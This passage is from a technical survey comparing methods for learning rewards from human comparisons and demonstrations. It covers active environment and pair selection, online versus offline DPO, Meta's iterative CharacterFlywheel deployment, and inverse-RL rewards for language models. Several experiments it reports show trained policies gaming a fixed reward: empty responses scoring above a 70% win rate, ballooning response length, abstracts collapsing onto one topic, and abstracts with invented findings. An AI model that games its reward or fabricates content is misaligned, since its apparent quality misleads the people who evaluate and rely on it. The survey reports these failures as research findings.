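As in the earlier theory, the reward is linear and the expert is soft-optimal. The learner knows the dynamics and the expert's temperature, the weight she gives to randomness. To estimate the reward, it sums the min-max losses from all rounds. The curvature of the loss again measures information. Let F_P be the information in one round under dynamics P, and M the total so far. F_P is zero in directions that correspond to potential shaping under P or to states unreachable under P. Villin and colleagues remove these directions from each round's loss so that noise doesn't shift the estimate along them.

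The learner then asks where another demonstration would add most. The information gain of P is

gain(P) = the largest value of (u·F_P u)/(u·M u) over all directions u that some environment on the list can reveal.

If F_P contained only one direction x, this would be x·M⁻¹x, the surprise of a pair in the theory of comparisons. After many demonstrations on the courier's old map, another one there has a small gain, but the first demonstration with the bridge closed has a large gain because it provides information about the reward that demonstrations on the old map can't.

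The gain also controls how well the learned reward transfers. Near the true reward, the loss under P is at most about the squared error in the weights as measured by F_P, which is at most gain(P) times the squared error as measured by M. A confidence set for adaptive data bounds the squared error measured by M at order d⋆/m, up to logarithms, where d⋆ is an effective dimension like the one for a single environment. The learner reduces the worst loss on the list by always choosing the environment with the largest gain.

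This rule is unreliable at the start because F_P depends on how the expert would behave under P, which depends on the unknown reward. A learner with a poor reward estimate may misjudge which environments are informative, and the confidence set isn't valid until the estimate is close to the truth in every direction that the list of environments can reveal. The algorithm therefore begins with a round-robin warm-up that visits the environments in turn, regardless of the data. Once the reward estimate is accurate enough, the estimated F_P is within a constant factor of the true one, and the learner can rely on it.

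After n rounds, of which the warm-up takes up at most half, the largest loss is of order

d⋆·d_U/(n·m),

up to logarithms, where d_U is the number of reward directions that the list as a whole can reveal. The guarantee holds for m up to a limit that grows with H². For a new environment outside the list, the bound has an additional term for directions that matter there but that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations do not reduce this term.

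The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. If the learner instead cycles through the environments throughout, the number of environments replaces d_U in the bound. The active rule therefore has the better guarantee only if there are more than d_U environments. The theorem also requires a very long warm-up. With ten steps, one demonstration per round, feature vectors no longer than 1 and a temperature of 1, the learner must collect information of nearly a million times d⋆ in every direction, not counting a logarithmic factor.

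The experiments used far less data than that. Villin and colleagues simulated experts in ten environments with 20 states and 5 actions each, with a budget of 100 single demonstrations, a third of which went to the warm-up. They also ran the active rule without a warm-up. For comparison, they included a 2024 method by Thomas Kleine Buening, Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis, which picks environments where the current reward estimate is expected to perform worst. That method had already produced more transferable rewards than random choice, but it has no guarantee on the number of demonstrations it needs. The table gives the largest loss over 1,000 new environments.

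| Method | Environments all equally different | Some much more different than others |
|---|---|---|
| Active, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active, with warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Buening and colleagues | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Round-robin | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| IRL in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

Most of the improvement in the first column comes from using several environments, since round-robin does almost as well as the active rule. Choosing environments carefully helps when some are nearly redundant and others are unusual. A reward learned in a single environment did worse in new ones than a copy of the expert's policy, contrary to the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies.

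The active rule saved the most demonstrations in a set of 100 random mazes, where the expert looks for one of three goals. Without a warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that round-robin reached with 100. The version with a warm-up, to which the theorem applies, caught up after about 60, though its warm-up covered fewer than half of the mazes. The active rule also needs less computation than the method of Buening and colleagues, because it reuses policies that the reward estimation has already computed. The older method has to train new policies, and their number grows with both the round and the length of the list.

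The active rule often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. A soft-optimal expert in such a maze wanders at random, so the learner infers that all the squares she can reach are equally good. This inference depends on the assumption that the expert is soft-optimal. A person who found every goal blocked might stop, and the learner would then infer that she liked the square where she stood. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to experts who don't fit the model, for example because the assumed temperature is wrong, but the bound then has an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of soft-optimal behaviour.

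## Experiments on adaptive comparisons

An online learner usually collects fresh responses from its current policy, chooses which pairs raters compare, and refits its reward model as the comparisons come in. Most experiments change several of these features together. In the few that separate them, fresh responses help fairly consistently, while the benefit of choosing pairs depends on the selection rule. A model replaced the human raters in all of the experiments except one company's tests on its own users.

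### Fresh responses without new labels

Researchers often call a method online if it trains on responses from the current policy, even if it scores those responses with a reward model fitted once to a fixed set of comparisons. Without new comparisons, the method gets no new information about what people want, so the theorems on adaptive comparisons don't apply to it.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters to stand in for the human rater, and used it to relabel four existing datasets on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations. The offline learner trained its policy directly on the relabelled pairs with IPO, a relative of DPO. The online learner fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs, then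 applied the same loss to new responses graded by that model. At equal KL divergence from the starting policy, the online learner generally had the higher win rate on all four datasets. Both learners got worse once they had moved too far from the starting policy.

The theory suggests coverage as the explanation, since fresh responses may contain information about directions that the old pairs miss. To test this, Tang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from the online run and trained an offline learner on them. This learner came close to the online one on the chatbot conversations but did little better than before on the other datasets.

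The statistical theory can't explain that gap, because the information matrix Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ and the maximum likelihood estimate don't depend on the order of the data. The difference presumably comes from the training procedure, which takes a limited number of small steps and may not reach the minimum of the loss. With a simpler loss that only trains the model to imitate the better response in each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as online training. The study therefore tests whether coverage is enough when the learner can't compute the exact estimate that the theorems assume, but it doesn't test the model of human choice.

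Better responses in the fixed dataset didn't close the gap either. When both responses in every pair came from the finished online policy, the offline learner barely improved on its starting point. It did better when at least one response came from the starting policy, so its improvement depended on the pairs resembling its own output.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) sharpened the puzzle in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They proved that fitting a reward and then training a policy on it gives the same policy as DPO, whatever the data cover. The result assumes that every candidate reward corresponds to a candidate policy and vice versa, and that the learner solves each optimisation problem exactly. Both procedures then maximise the same likelihood, one over rewards and the other over policies, and the policy's own samples add no information about human preferences.

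They then compared the procedures on a summarisation task with Pythia language models. Both learners used DPO with the same settings, starting checkpoint and human comparisons. The online learner drew 25 responses to each prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked as a pair. GPT-4o judged the summaries. The online learner's win rate was 10–12 percentage points higher, and this lead stayed roughly constant as the number of human comparisons changed. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on the same comparisons.

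Swamy and colleagues propose that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. On this account, the reward model learns a fairly simple rule from limited data, and the second step searches only among policies that are good under some simple rule. DPO has to learn the policy directly, which is more complicated. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as a reward model of the same size as the policy.

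Their explanation predicts that the advantage of online training should vanish when writing is as easy as judging. Online training added at most about one percentage point for two-word summaries, and it added nothing when the labels came from ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with a reference summary. Coverage could also explain the two-word result, because there are far fewer two-word summaries and a fixed dataset covers them better, but the ROUGE-L result is harder to explain this way.

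In the theory for linear rewards, the difficulty of learning depends on the number of weights, not on whether those weights describe a reward or a policy. These experiments test that assumption and suggest it fails for neural networks. They don't test the Bradley–Terry model or any query rule, because nobody supplied new labels for the online learner's pairs.

### Ten times fewer labels

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), the learner does get new labels. This Google DeepMind study adapts a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, using 200,000 training prompts on writing, coding, mathematics and other topics. A simulator provides the choices. It scores both responses with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, then draws a choice with the Bradley–Terry probability.

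Asghari and colleagues compared four methods:

- **Offline.** The starting policy generates all the pairs. The learner fits one reward model to the choices, then trains the policy on it.
- **Periodic.** After every 400 batches of 64 choices, the learner retrains both models on all the data so far, and the new policy generates the next pairs.
- **Online.** The learner adjusts both models after every batch. For each prompt it samples 16 responses from the current policy and asks about two of them at random.
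- **Information-directed.** The learner does the same, but asks about the pair whose outcome its reward model is most uncertain about.

To measure that uncertainty, the last method adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. They start from different random weights, so they tend to agree where the data settle the answer and disagree elsewhere. Each network predicts the probability that one response beats the other, and the learner picks the pair for which these predictions vary most. To a first approximation,

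variance of the predicted probability ≈ (slope of the sigmoid)² × (variance of the reward gap).

The rule therefore avoids pairs about which the learner has little uncertainty and pairs in which one response is strongly favored, much like the weighted surprise of Das and colleagues. For a prompt to classify a comment's sentiment as positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

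The policy update raises or lowers the probability of a response Y in proportion to

P(Y beats Y′) − 1/2 + ε,

where the reward model supplies the probability and ε is a small positive constant. Without this constant, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, the online learner's win rate eventually collapsed. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse but cost performance. A penalty also keeps the policy close to a running average of its own past weights. The theorems on KL penalties assume a fixed reference model, so they don't cover this version.

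The information-directed method used fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000. The periodic and online methods also did much better than the offline one.

The tenfold saving can't be credited to exploration alone, because the two methods differ in many ways. The offline method generates all its pairs with the starting policy, fits its reward model before training the policy, and has no nudge. The other method uses new responses, constantly refits its reward model, chooses its pairs, and makes additional policy updates. However, even the offline method trains its policy on fresh responses graded by a fixed reward model, which Tang and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues would call online, so the saving comes on top of the effect they measured.

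The comparison between the online and information-directed methods comes closest to an ablation of exploration. Both sample 16 responses from the current policy and refit after every batch. They differ in how they choose the pair to compare and in the last part of the reward model, which is linear in the online method and a small neural network in the information-directed one. Asghari and colleagues report that the network didn't improve the other methods, so the choice of pairs is the most likely cause of the remaining difference in performance. Their other ablations concern the nudge and the reward model itself. Their best method without a reward model did somewhat better than offline training but didn't beat the online method. No method tested refits continually on pairs from the starting policy, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of refitting from the benefit of sampling responses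 from the current policy.

In terms of the theory, the study tests whether a learner can create its own coverage by asking about uncertain pairs. The theorems do not cover this setting, because the features change during training and the true reward, which comes from a far larger model, probably lies outside the learner's class. The other assumptions hold because the simulator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly and draws fresh noise for every answer. The study measures only the quality of the trained policy, so it has no bearing on the regret bounds.

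### The thousandfold gain is an extrapolation

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method with a million labels would match offline training with a billion. They fitted

w(n) = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. Setting the two curves equal shows that the number of offline labels needed to match n labels grows as a power of n. The power is the ratio of the two values of b. If 20,000 labels are worth 200,000 and a million are worth a billion, this ratio is about 2.2.

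Small changes in the ratio greatly change the projected gain. With a ratio of 1.5 and the same tenfold gain at 20,000 labels, the gain at a million labels would be about 70-fold. The projection also extends the offline curve to one billion choices, 5,000 times the 200,000 that the experiment's training prompts allow.

Another weakness of the formula is that both curves approach a win rate of 100%, which under the Bradley–Terry model requires ever larger reward gaps. If no response's reward could exceed the baseline's by more than 2, the win rate would never exceed 88%. Unlike the tenfold gain, which was measured, the thousandfold gain depends on the curves keeping their shape.

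### When random pairs do as well

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, kept fresh responses in both arms and varied only the selection. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B with online DPO, using 10,000 examples each for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Both arms had the same number of labels and training steps. One chose pairs at random. The other followed a rule with two stages:

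1. Keep the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated as the average of −log π(y|s) over responses y sampled from the current policy.
2. Among pairs of responses to these prompts, label those with the largest gap in implicit reward, the reward that DPO reads off the policy's own probabilities.

The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and included the stronger Skywork and the safety-focused Beaver. In each setting, the judge also measured the win rate against the starting policy. The results below are based on mean win rates over three seeds.

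| Task | Combinations of model and judge | Random selection higher | Active selection higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Helpfulness | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| General instructions | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. With GPT-5 judges, however, random selection did better than active selection in all six cases. For Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, random selection had a win rate of 85% and active selection 66%. On general instructions judged by the full GPT-5, random selection had a win rate of 55% and active selection 49%, so the active learner ended slightly worse than its starting policy. Active selection also took 20 times as long per round (181 seconds versus 9).

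Active selection did sometimes prevent a collapse. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness with Beaver as the judge, random selection reduced its average score on standard benchmarks by 9.6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between seeds, while the score hardly changed with active selection. But when Gemma-2B was trained on general instructions with Skywork, it lost more than 9 points under both selection rules.

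The collapses also show that a judge's win rate can be a poor measure of response quality. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver, all 16 sampled responses were empty after 500 steps, but the win rate had risen above 70%.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The results don't conflict, because the selection rules are close to opposites. A large gap in implicit reward means the policy already predicts the winner confidently. If the policy is right, the answer provides little information, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at large gaps. Asghari and colleagues' rule would skip such a pair unless the ensemble's predictions for it disagreed.

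Entropy doesn't measure uncertainty about the reward either. If a prompt has a hundred equally good answers in different words, the policy's entropy is high, but comparing those answers is nearly useless. The formula also adds up log-probabilities over the whole response, which favours prompts with long answers. Nothing in the theory of adaptive comparisons predicts that this rule will beat random choice, although Oh and colleagues describe it as based on uncertainty. They acknowledge that they tested only one active rule.

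Oh and colleagues also used smaller models and fewer prompts than Asghari and colleagues, and they did not use a separate reward model. Asghari and colleagues found methods without a reward model uncompetitive.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs are enough because responses from a well-trained model are already so informative. But the online method of Asghari and colleagues drew its random pairs from such responses, and choosing pairs by variance still did better. Their result counts against a general claim that random selection is enough, though it may be hard to beat with a poor selection rule or a small budget.

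### Choosing prompts by disagreement

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) tests prompt selection more cleanly. The learner samples 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model in an ensemble votes for the best one. If the votes are scattered, the learner sends a pair to the rater. If they mostly agree, the ensemble labels a pair itself, and only the policy trains on that label, so that the reward models don't learn from their own predictions.

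In a control experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, the learner sent the same share of prompts to the rater but picked them at random. The rest of the algorithm was unchanged. Averaged over three seeds, selecting prompts by disagreement gave a higher win rate at every label budget the two versions shared. The benefit therefore comes from which prompts get labels, not just from using fewer labels.

The experiment by Singhal and colleagues is relevant to the proof by Das and colleagues that a learner can fail badly if it picks prompts uniformly at random. But the theorem concerns the loss on the worst prompt, and Singhal and colleagues averaged win rates over prompts. Their experiment therefore supports the advice to choose prompts rather than sample them uniformly, but it does not test the guarantee.

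It also leaves out the noise that the theorems assume, because the rater was a reward model that always preferred the response with the higher score. People's answers about a close pair would be little better than coin tosses, and so much less informative than the reward model's. The algorithm reduces this problem by discarding pairs that the ensemble predicts will be near-ties.

*AERO* showed a clearer advantage over other methods in label savings than in quality. The table gives final win rates, corrected for response length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of instruction following. SEA is an earlier active method, and plain online DPO does not select prompts or pairs.

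| Model | *AERO* | SEA | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.3% (31,500 labels) | 14.2% (45,300) | 12.9% (64,000) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.7% (27,300) | 11.5% (45,300) | 8.8% (64,000) |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.4% (18,300) | 44.4% (27,300) | 40.5% (38,400) |

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) introduces SEA, which draws one plausible reward function at random and selects the response with the highest reward under that function. How it selects the second response depends on who will see the pair. For live users, the goal is low regret, so SEA draws another plausible reward function and selects the response with the highest reward under that one, which gives both responses a chance of being the best. For paid labellers, the goal is a good final policy, so SEA selects the response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. Singhal and colleagues tested only the case of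 paid labellers.

### Repeated rounds in deployed products

Developers have collected preferences in repeated rounds for years. Asghari and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Yuntao Bai and colleagues with showing that updating models this way improves performance. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more detailed account, describing 15 generations of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

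In each round, Meta gathered conversations with the latest model and had trained annotators compare alternative responses. Meta then refitted its reward models, trained a new version of the chat model starting from Llama 3.1, and tested it for a week on randomly assigned users. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which measures how regularly people used the product, and 19.4% in depth, which measures how much active users used it.

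The account includes direct evidence on refitting. The table shows how often reward models predicted annotators' choices in live conversations. One model used data only up to September 2024, and the others also used the batch in question.

| Batch of comparisons | September model | Model refitted with that batch |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 60.8% | – |
| 18 October | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| 18 November | 50.0% | 62.8% |
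| 29 December | 51.3% | 66.9% |

Within a month, the September model did no better on new conversations than a coin toss. In the theory, one fixed set of weights explains every answer, and a model can fail on new responses if the old data didn't cover them. In a live product, people's preferences may also change. Meta's figures suggest that the problem was coverage, because the refitted models predicted the old comparisons about as well as before. If preferences had reversed, the old and new answers would have conflicted, making it hard for one model to predict both.

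One of Meta's experiments nearly isolates the value of fresh data. Starting from the same checkpoint, Meta trained one model on prompts from conversations with the latest version and another on prompts from earlier versions. Among randomly assigned users, the fresh prompts increased depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. Recent conversations may also differ in topic, so the gains may not come entirely from using prompts closer to the current policy.

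Meta relied too heavily on its reward model despite refitting it. The reward model for user conversations predicted a 70.7% win rate for version 12 over its predecessor, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% and engagement breadth barely changed. Meta has since aimed to keep this predicted win rate below 65%, a practical form of pessimism. The regret theorems wouldn't have predicted the failure even if all their assumptions had held, because they bound the loss in the reward behind people's comparisons, not the loss in engagement.

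The tests on users show that one complete model drew more engagement than another, but not which change was responsible. Between versions, Meta changed the training data, the reward models, the questions it asked annotators and the training algorithm. It also added image generation, which by itself increased breadth by 1.7% in version 9. Nie and colleagues note that the growth in engagement over the whole period isn't entirely due to the models. To measure the effect of adaptivity, Meta would have needed a version trained on the same number of comparisons, all collected from the first model, and it reports no such version.

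## Experiments on rewards learned from demonstrations

Training a language model on a reward inferred from demonstrations often works better than imitating the demonstrations alone, although imitation did clearly better on one chemistry task. Researchers make IRL practical for text by replacing the sum over all possible responses with a few responses from the model. The learned reward then depends on which model supplied those responses.

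### The model's own responses as rejected alternatives

IRL theory requires the learner to know the transitions, which is automatically true in text generation. But the likelihood includes a sum over everything the expert could have written, which is infeasible to compute.

Behavioural cloning of language models, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning, avoids this sum by predicting the demonstration one token at a time, so each prediction needs only a sum over the vocabulary. However, it produces a policy without a separate reward.

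To fit a separate reward r, suppose that the expert follows the best policy for r under a KL penalty, π_r(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)·exp(η·r(x,y)), where x is the prompt and y the response. The gradient of a demonstration's log-likelihood is then

η·[(gradient of r at the demonstration) − (average gradient of r over responses from π_r)].

Each update raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers the reward of responses that π_r would generate. Sampling from π_r exactly would require fully retraining the policy after every reward update. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) instead samples from the current policy and alternates between updating the reward and improving the policy.

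Other methods turn the problem into classification. They pair each demonstration with a response from the model and fit the Bradley–Terry formula as if a person had preferred the demonstration. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, explain what this estimates. If μ is the expert's distribution and π the model that supplied the rejected responses, a sufficiently flexible score ranks responses by

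log μ(y|x) − log π(y|x).

This formula removes the sum over responses but requires a new assumption. The score equals the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, only if μ is proportional to π·exp(r), which means the expert must be soft-optimal relative to the model that wrote the rejected responses. The table applies the formula to the email example with two different models.

| Email | True reward | How often the expert sends it | Score if the model sends all three equally often | Score if the model sends them 90%, 8% and 2% of the time |
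|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 67% | 0.69 | −0.30 |
| B | 0 | 24% | −0.31 | 1.12 |
| C | −1 | 9% | −1.31 | 1.50 |

With the first model, the scores are 1 apart, as the rewards are. The second model sends the best email more often than the expert does, so the order of the scores reverses. The score measures what the expert does more often than the model, so training on it moves a policy towards the expert's mix of responses. The policy can match the expert, but the score penalizes any improvement on her.

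An earlier method called SPIN uses DPO to train on pairs of demonstrations and the model's own responses. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Rewarding PPO* that SPIN assumes the demonstrations are always preferable, and that its performance may suffer when they aren't.

### Combining demonstrations with comparisons

Li, Zeng and colleagues use demonstrations alongside ordinary comparisons. They choose the reward that maximises

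w·(log-likelihood of the demonstrations) + (log-likelihood of the comparisons).

The first term uses the best policy for the reward, and the second uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Setting w to zero gives ordinary RLHF. Independence of irrelevant alternatives lets one choice model cover both terms.

If that model is right, combining demonstrations with comparisons makes the reward estimate more precise. In the email example, adding 100 comparisons to 100 demonstrations lowers the standard error of the weight on courtesy from about 0.32 to 0.26. But the same reward must now fit the choices of both experts and raters, and the learner has to know how consistent the experts are relative to the raters.

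Li, Zeng and colleagues compared the method with standard RLHF, which uses demonstrations only to fine-tune the starting model and comparisons only to fit the reward. They report that joint learning outperformed existing methods by large margins on language models and simulated robots. The published version, *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (2025), adds that the gains were largest when one type of data was much scarcer than the other. One would expect standard RLHF to be weakest in that case, since its reward model can't learn from demonstrations when comparisons are scarce. The experiments measure the value of using both types of data together, so they can't show which type is worth more.

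### Rewards inside a fine-tuned model

A model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning already contains a reward. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that fine-tuning is a special case of an IRL method called inverse soft-Q learning. For text, the log-probability of each token satisfies

log π_SFT(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where π_SFT is the fine-tuned model and V(s) is the soft-optimal value of continuing from the text s. The log-probability is therefore the reward plus potential shaping, and it scores every token, not only the finished response.

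This reward can't improve the policy by itself. With the usual entropy bonus, the best policy for log π_SFT is π_SFT. Without the bonus, short responses have an advantage, because every extra token adds a negative number. Li, Vu and colleagues solve this by subtracting the log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning:

r̂(s,a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s).

With a KL penalty for moving away from π_SFT, the best policy for r̂ is proportional to π_SFT·(π_SFT/π_half)^η. This policy goes further in the direction fine-tuning was already moving. If the model gave the better of two responses 60% of the time at the halfway point and 70% at the end, the new policy gives it 85% of the time at η = 2. The method assumes that going further in the same direction is an improvement, and the demonstrations alone are not enough to confirm this.

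Li, Vu and colleagues tested the method with 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a dataset of responses written largely by language models. They trained four models of four to eight billion parameters and used GPT-4o as the judge. The new policies beat their fine-tuned starting points in all 12 combinations of model and test set, with win rates from 55% to 67%. Without the halfway checkpoint, the win rate was below 50% in 11 of the 12.

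The test prompts were new, but the reinforcement learning stage reused the prompts from the demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the learned reward r̂ is accurate on other prompts. The accompanying guarantee is also weak for long texts. If a policy gains m under r̂, its gain under the true reward is at least m − 2H·e, where H is the number of tokens and e is the largest error in the reward of any token. For 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, this lower bound is m − 10.

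Zhang and colleagues do test a reward of this kind on new prompts. Their baseline is the pretrained model instead of a halfway checkpoint. They fine-tuned on demonstrations from the TULU-v2 dataset and ran reinforcement learning on prompts from UltraFeedback. For Mistral-7B, the average score on four benchmarks rose from 30.0 to 32.4. They warn that the reward may generalise poorly if the pretrained model is small or the demonstrations are of low quality.

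### A reward with few weights

PARED, the method of Wiliński and colleagues, has the reward closest to the linear rewards of the theory. It describes each response by eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the shares of five topics, and length. It trains a logistic classifier on these features, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all, to separate demonstrations from the policy's responses. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that a response is a demonstration. During training, PARED refits the classifier to the policy's latest responses.

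In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and each audience had its own classifier. The table gives win rates against the original Qwen2.5-3B model on held-out prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| Method | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| PARED from the original model | 64.6% | 72.1% |
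| PARED after fine-tuning | 65.5% | 85.8% |

Using the learned reward alone worked better than copying the demonstrations when there were few of them, but worse when there were many. IRL theory suggests this pattern when the reward is simpler to describe than the policy. A learner can estimate the reward's 44 weights from a small sample, but those weights can't express everything about good responses that a learner could find in a large one.

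Wiliński and colleagues also used the same kind of data to train a policy directly with DPO, with demonstrations as the preferred responses and saved model responses as the rejected ones. The win rate was 46.9% when DPO started from the original model and 82.0% when it started after fine-tuning. None of their baselines used human preference labels, but PARED does receive outside judgements of quality through the Gemma scores.

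Refitting mattered because the initial classifier had learned that demonstrations tended to be longer. When Wiliński and colleagues froze the classifier, the fine-tuned model's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The win rate was 58.1%, far below that of fine-tuning alone. With refitting, responses stayed near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, giving a win rate of 83.7% even with a frozen classifier.

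PARED's results varied on another model and another dataset, with a new reward fitted each time. With Gemma 3 4B, PARED raised the win rate after fine-tuning from 50.1% to 61.8%. But a policy that maximised the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores reached 75.9%, so the learned weights did worse than equal weights on two features. With Qwen2.5-3B on UltraFeedback prompts, PARED won 71.7% of decided comparisons when it started from the original model and 66.6% when it started from the fine-tuned one, compared with 56.1% for fine-tuning alone.

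### Recognising quality or recognising the source?

A classifier may learn to recognise who wrote a response without learning what makes it good. In a separate test, PARED's classifiers scored a random GPT-5.1 demonstration above a random response from another model, GPT-OSS-20B, 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. Yet when the classifiers picked the best of 16 responses from GPT-OSS-20B, their choice beat a random one in only 58% of decided cases. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 responses were too similar for selection to help much.

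Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, change the training data to discourage this shortcut. Their demonstrations contain reasoning and a final answer. They label the expert's responses as positive, along with any model response that reaches the same answer. The negative examples are the model's other responses and copies of the expert's reasoning with deliberate errors, so both classes include text from both sources. In an ablation on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B solved 56% of the problems when matching model responses were labelled positive and 31% when they were not.

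The main experiments used three models and three datasets. The table shows accuracy for the most stable version, which scores a response only at its end.

| Dataset and method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, fine-tuning | 70.1% | 66.6% | 76.6% |
| GSM8K, learned reward | 85.8% | 80.6% | 90.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, fine-tuning | 48.1% | 47.2% | 53.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, learned reward | 48.5% | 43.3% | 55.6% |
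| MedReason, fine-tuning | 65.4% | 79.5% | 67.4% |
| MedReason, learned reward | 67.1% | 77.6% | 68.9% |

The learned reward won in seven of nine cases, but outside GSM8K its gains were at most 1.7 points, with margins of error around 2 points. A reward that checks for the correct answer did better in all nine. The agreement rule is close to such a check, because the expert's answer is usually correct. The large gains on GSM8K may therefore come more from checking answers than from anything the classifier inferred from the expert's reasoning.

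Fanconi and colleagues also tested whether the rewards transfer to other models. They used classifiers built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B to pick the best of 16 responses from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy rose by 1.9 to 13.0 points in all 18 combinations of classifier and task, including those where the classifier came from a different dataset. This is stronger evidence of transfer than PARED's, because the reward stayed fixed while the model changed.

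### Larger judges

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) replaces the small classifier with a language model called a judge. The demonstrations are final answers without reasoning. The policy writes its reasoning before its answer, but the judge sees only the answer. The reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer comes from the reference set. The policy and the judge both train throughout.

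Bou and colleagues compared this method with fine-tuning on the reference answers and with training on a reward for correct answers. They used three tasks with checkable answers, including Countdown-Code, which asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and a chemistry task, which asks for a molecule's formula given its structure. All the models belong to the Qwen3 family.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Reward for correct answers | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
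|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% (0.6 billion parameters) | 94.9% (4 billion) |
| Countdown-Code | 44.9% | 85.8% | 71.8% (1.7 billion) | 87.8% (32 billion) |
| Chemical formulas | 94.5% | 67.9% | 77.3% (8 billion) | 81.6% (32 billion) |

Fine-tuning on bare answers presumably teaches the model to skip intermediate steps, which severely hurts performance on long multiplication. On chemical formulas, however, this fine-tuning beat every version of the learned reward. The judge narrowly beat the reward for correct answers on the first two tasks, but the comparison isn't equal because Bou and colleagues trained with the judge for longer.

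They also trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from the title alone. Biomedical experts saw one real and one generated abstract and tried to identify the generated one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time when the abstract came from the trained model, 44% when it came from the model before training, and 21–37% when it came from one of three frontier models. Five language models given the same task chose wrongly 35% of the time for the trained model's abstracts, and at most 4% of the time for those produced by fine-tuning or the frontier models.

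This experiment rewards abstracts for resembling real ones, which often report preliminary findings. The trained model had no findings to report, but its later abstracts included invented ones. To get truthful abstracts, a developer would have to give the real results to both the policy and the judge, as Bou and colleagues propose for future work.

As with PARED, a frozen reward failed. In a simpler task, the policy had to write biomedical abstracts without being told the field. When a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the abstracts, the policy's reward rose steadily, but 125 of 128 final abstracts were about oysters and microplastics. With a judge that kept training, almost all the abstracts were biomedical and their topics remained diverse.

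### Demonstrations or comparisons for the same money?

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment* (2024) recommends demonstrations because comparisons have noisy labels, high annotation costs and privacy problems. A test of the cost claim would pay two groups for the same amount of time, one to write responses and the other to compare responses, and then train a reward on each group's data. None of the experiments described here ran this test.

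Only Zhang and colleagues compared a reward learned from demonstrations with one trained on preferences. On a test of instruction following, Llama 3 8B scored 28.4% after fine-tuning, 31.1% with the preference-trained reward and 41.5% with the demonstration-based reward. But the preference-trained reward was a publicly available model that had learned from other data, so the training budgets weren't equal. They also didn't report its result on AlpacaEval, a test of conversational ability on which a preference-trained reward might have done better.

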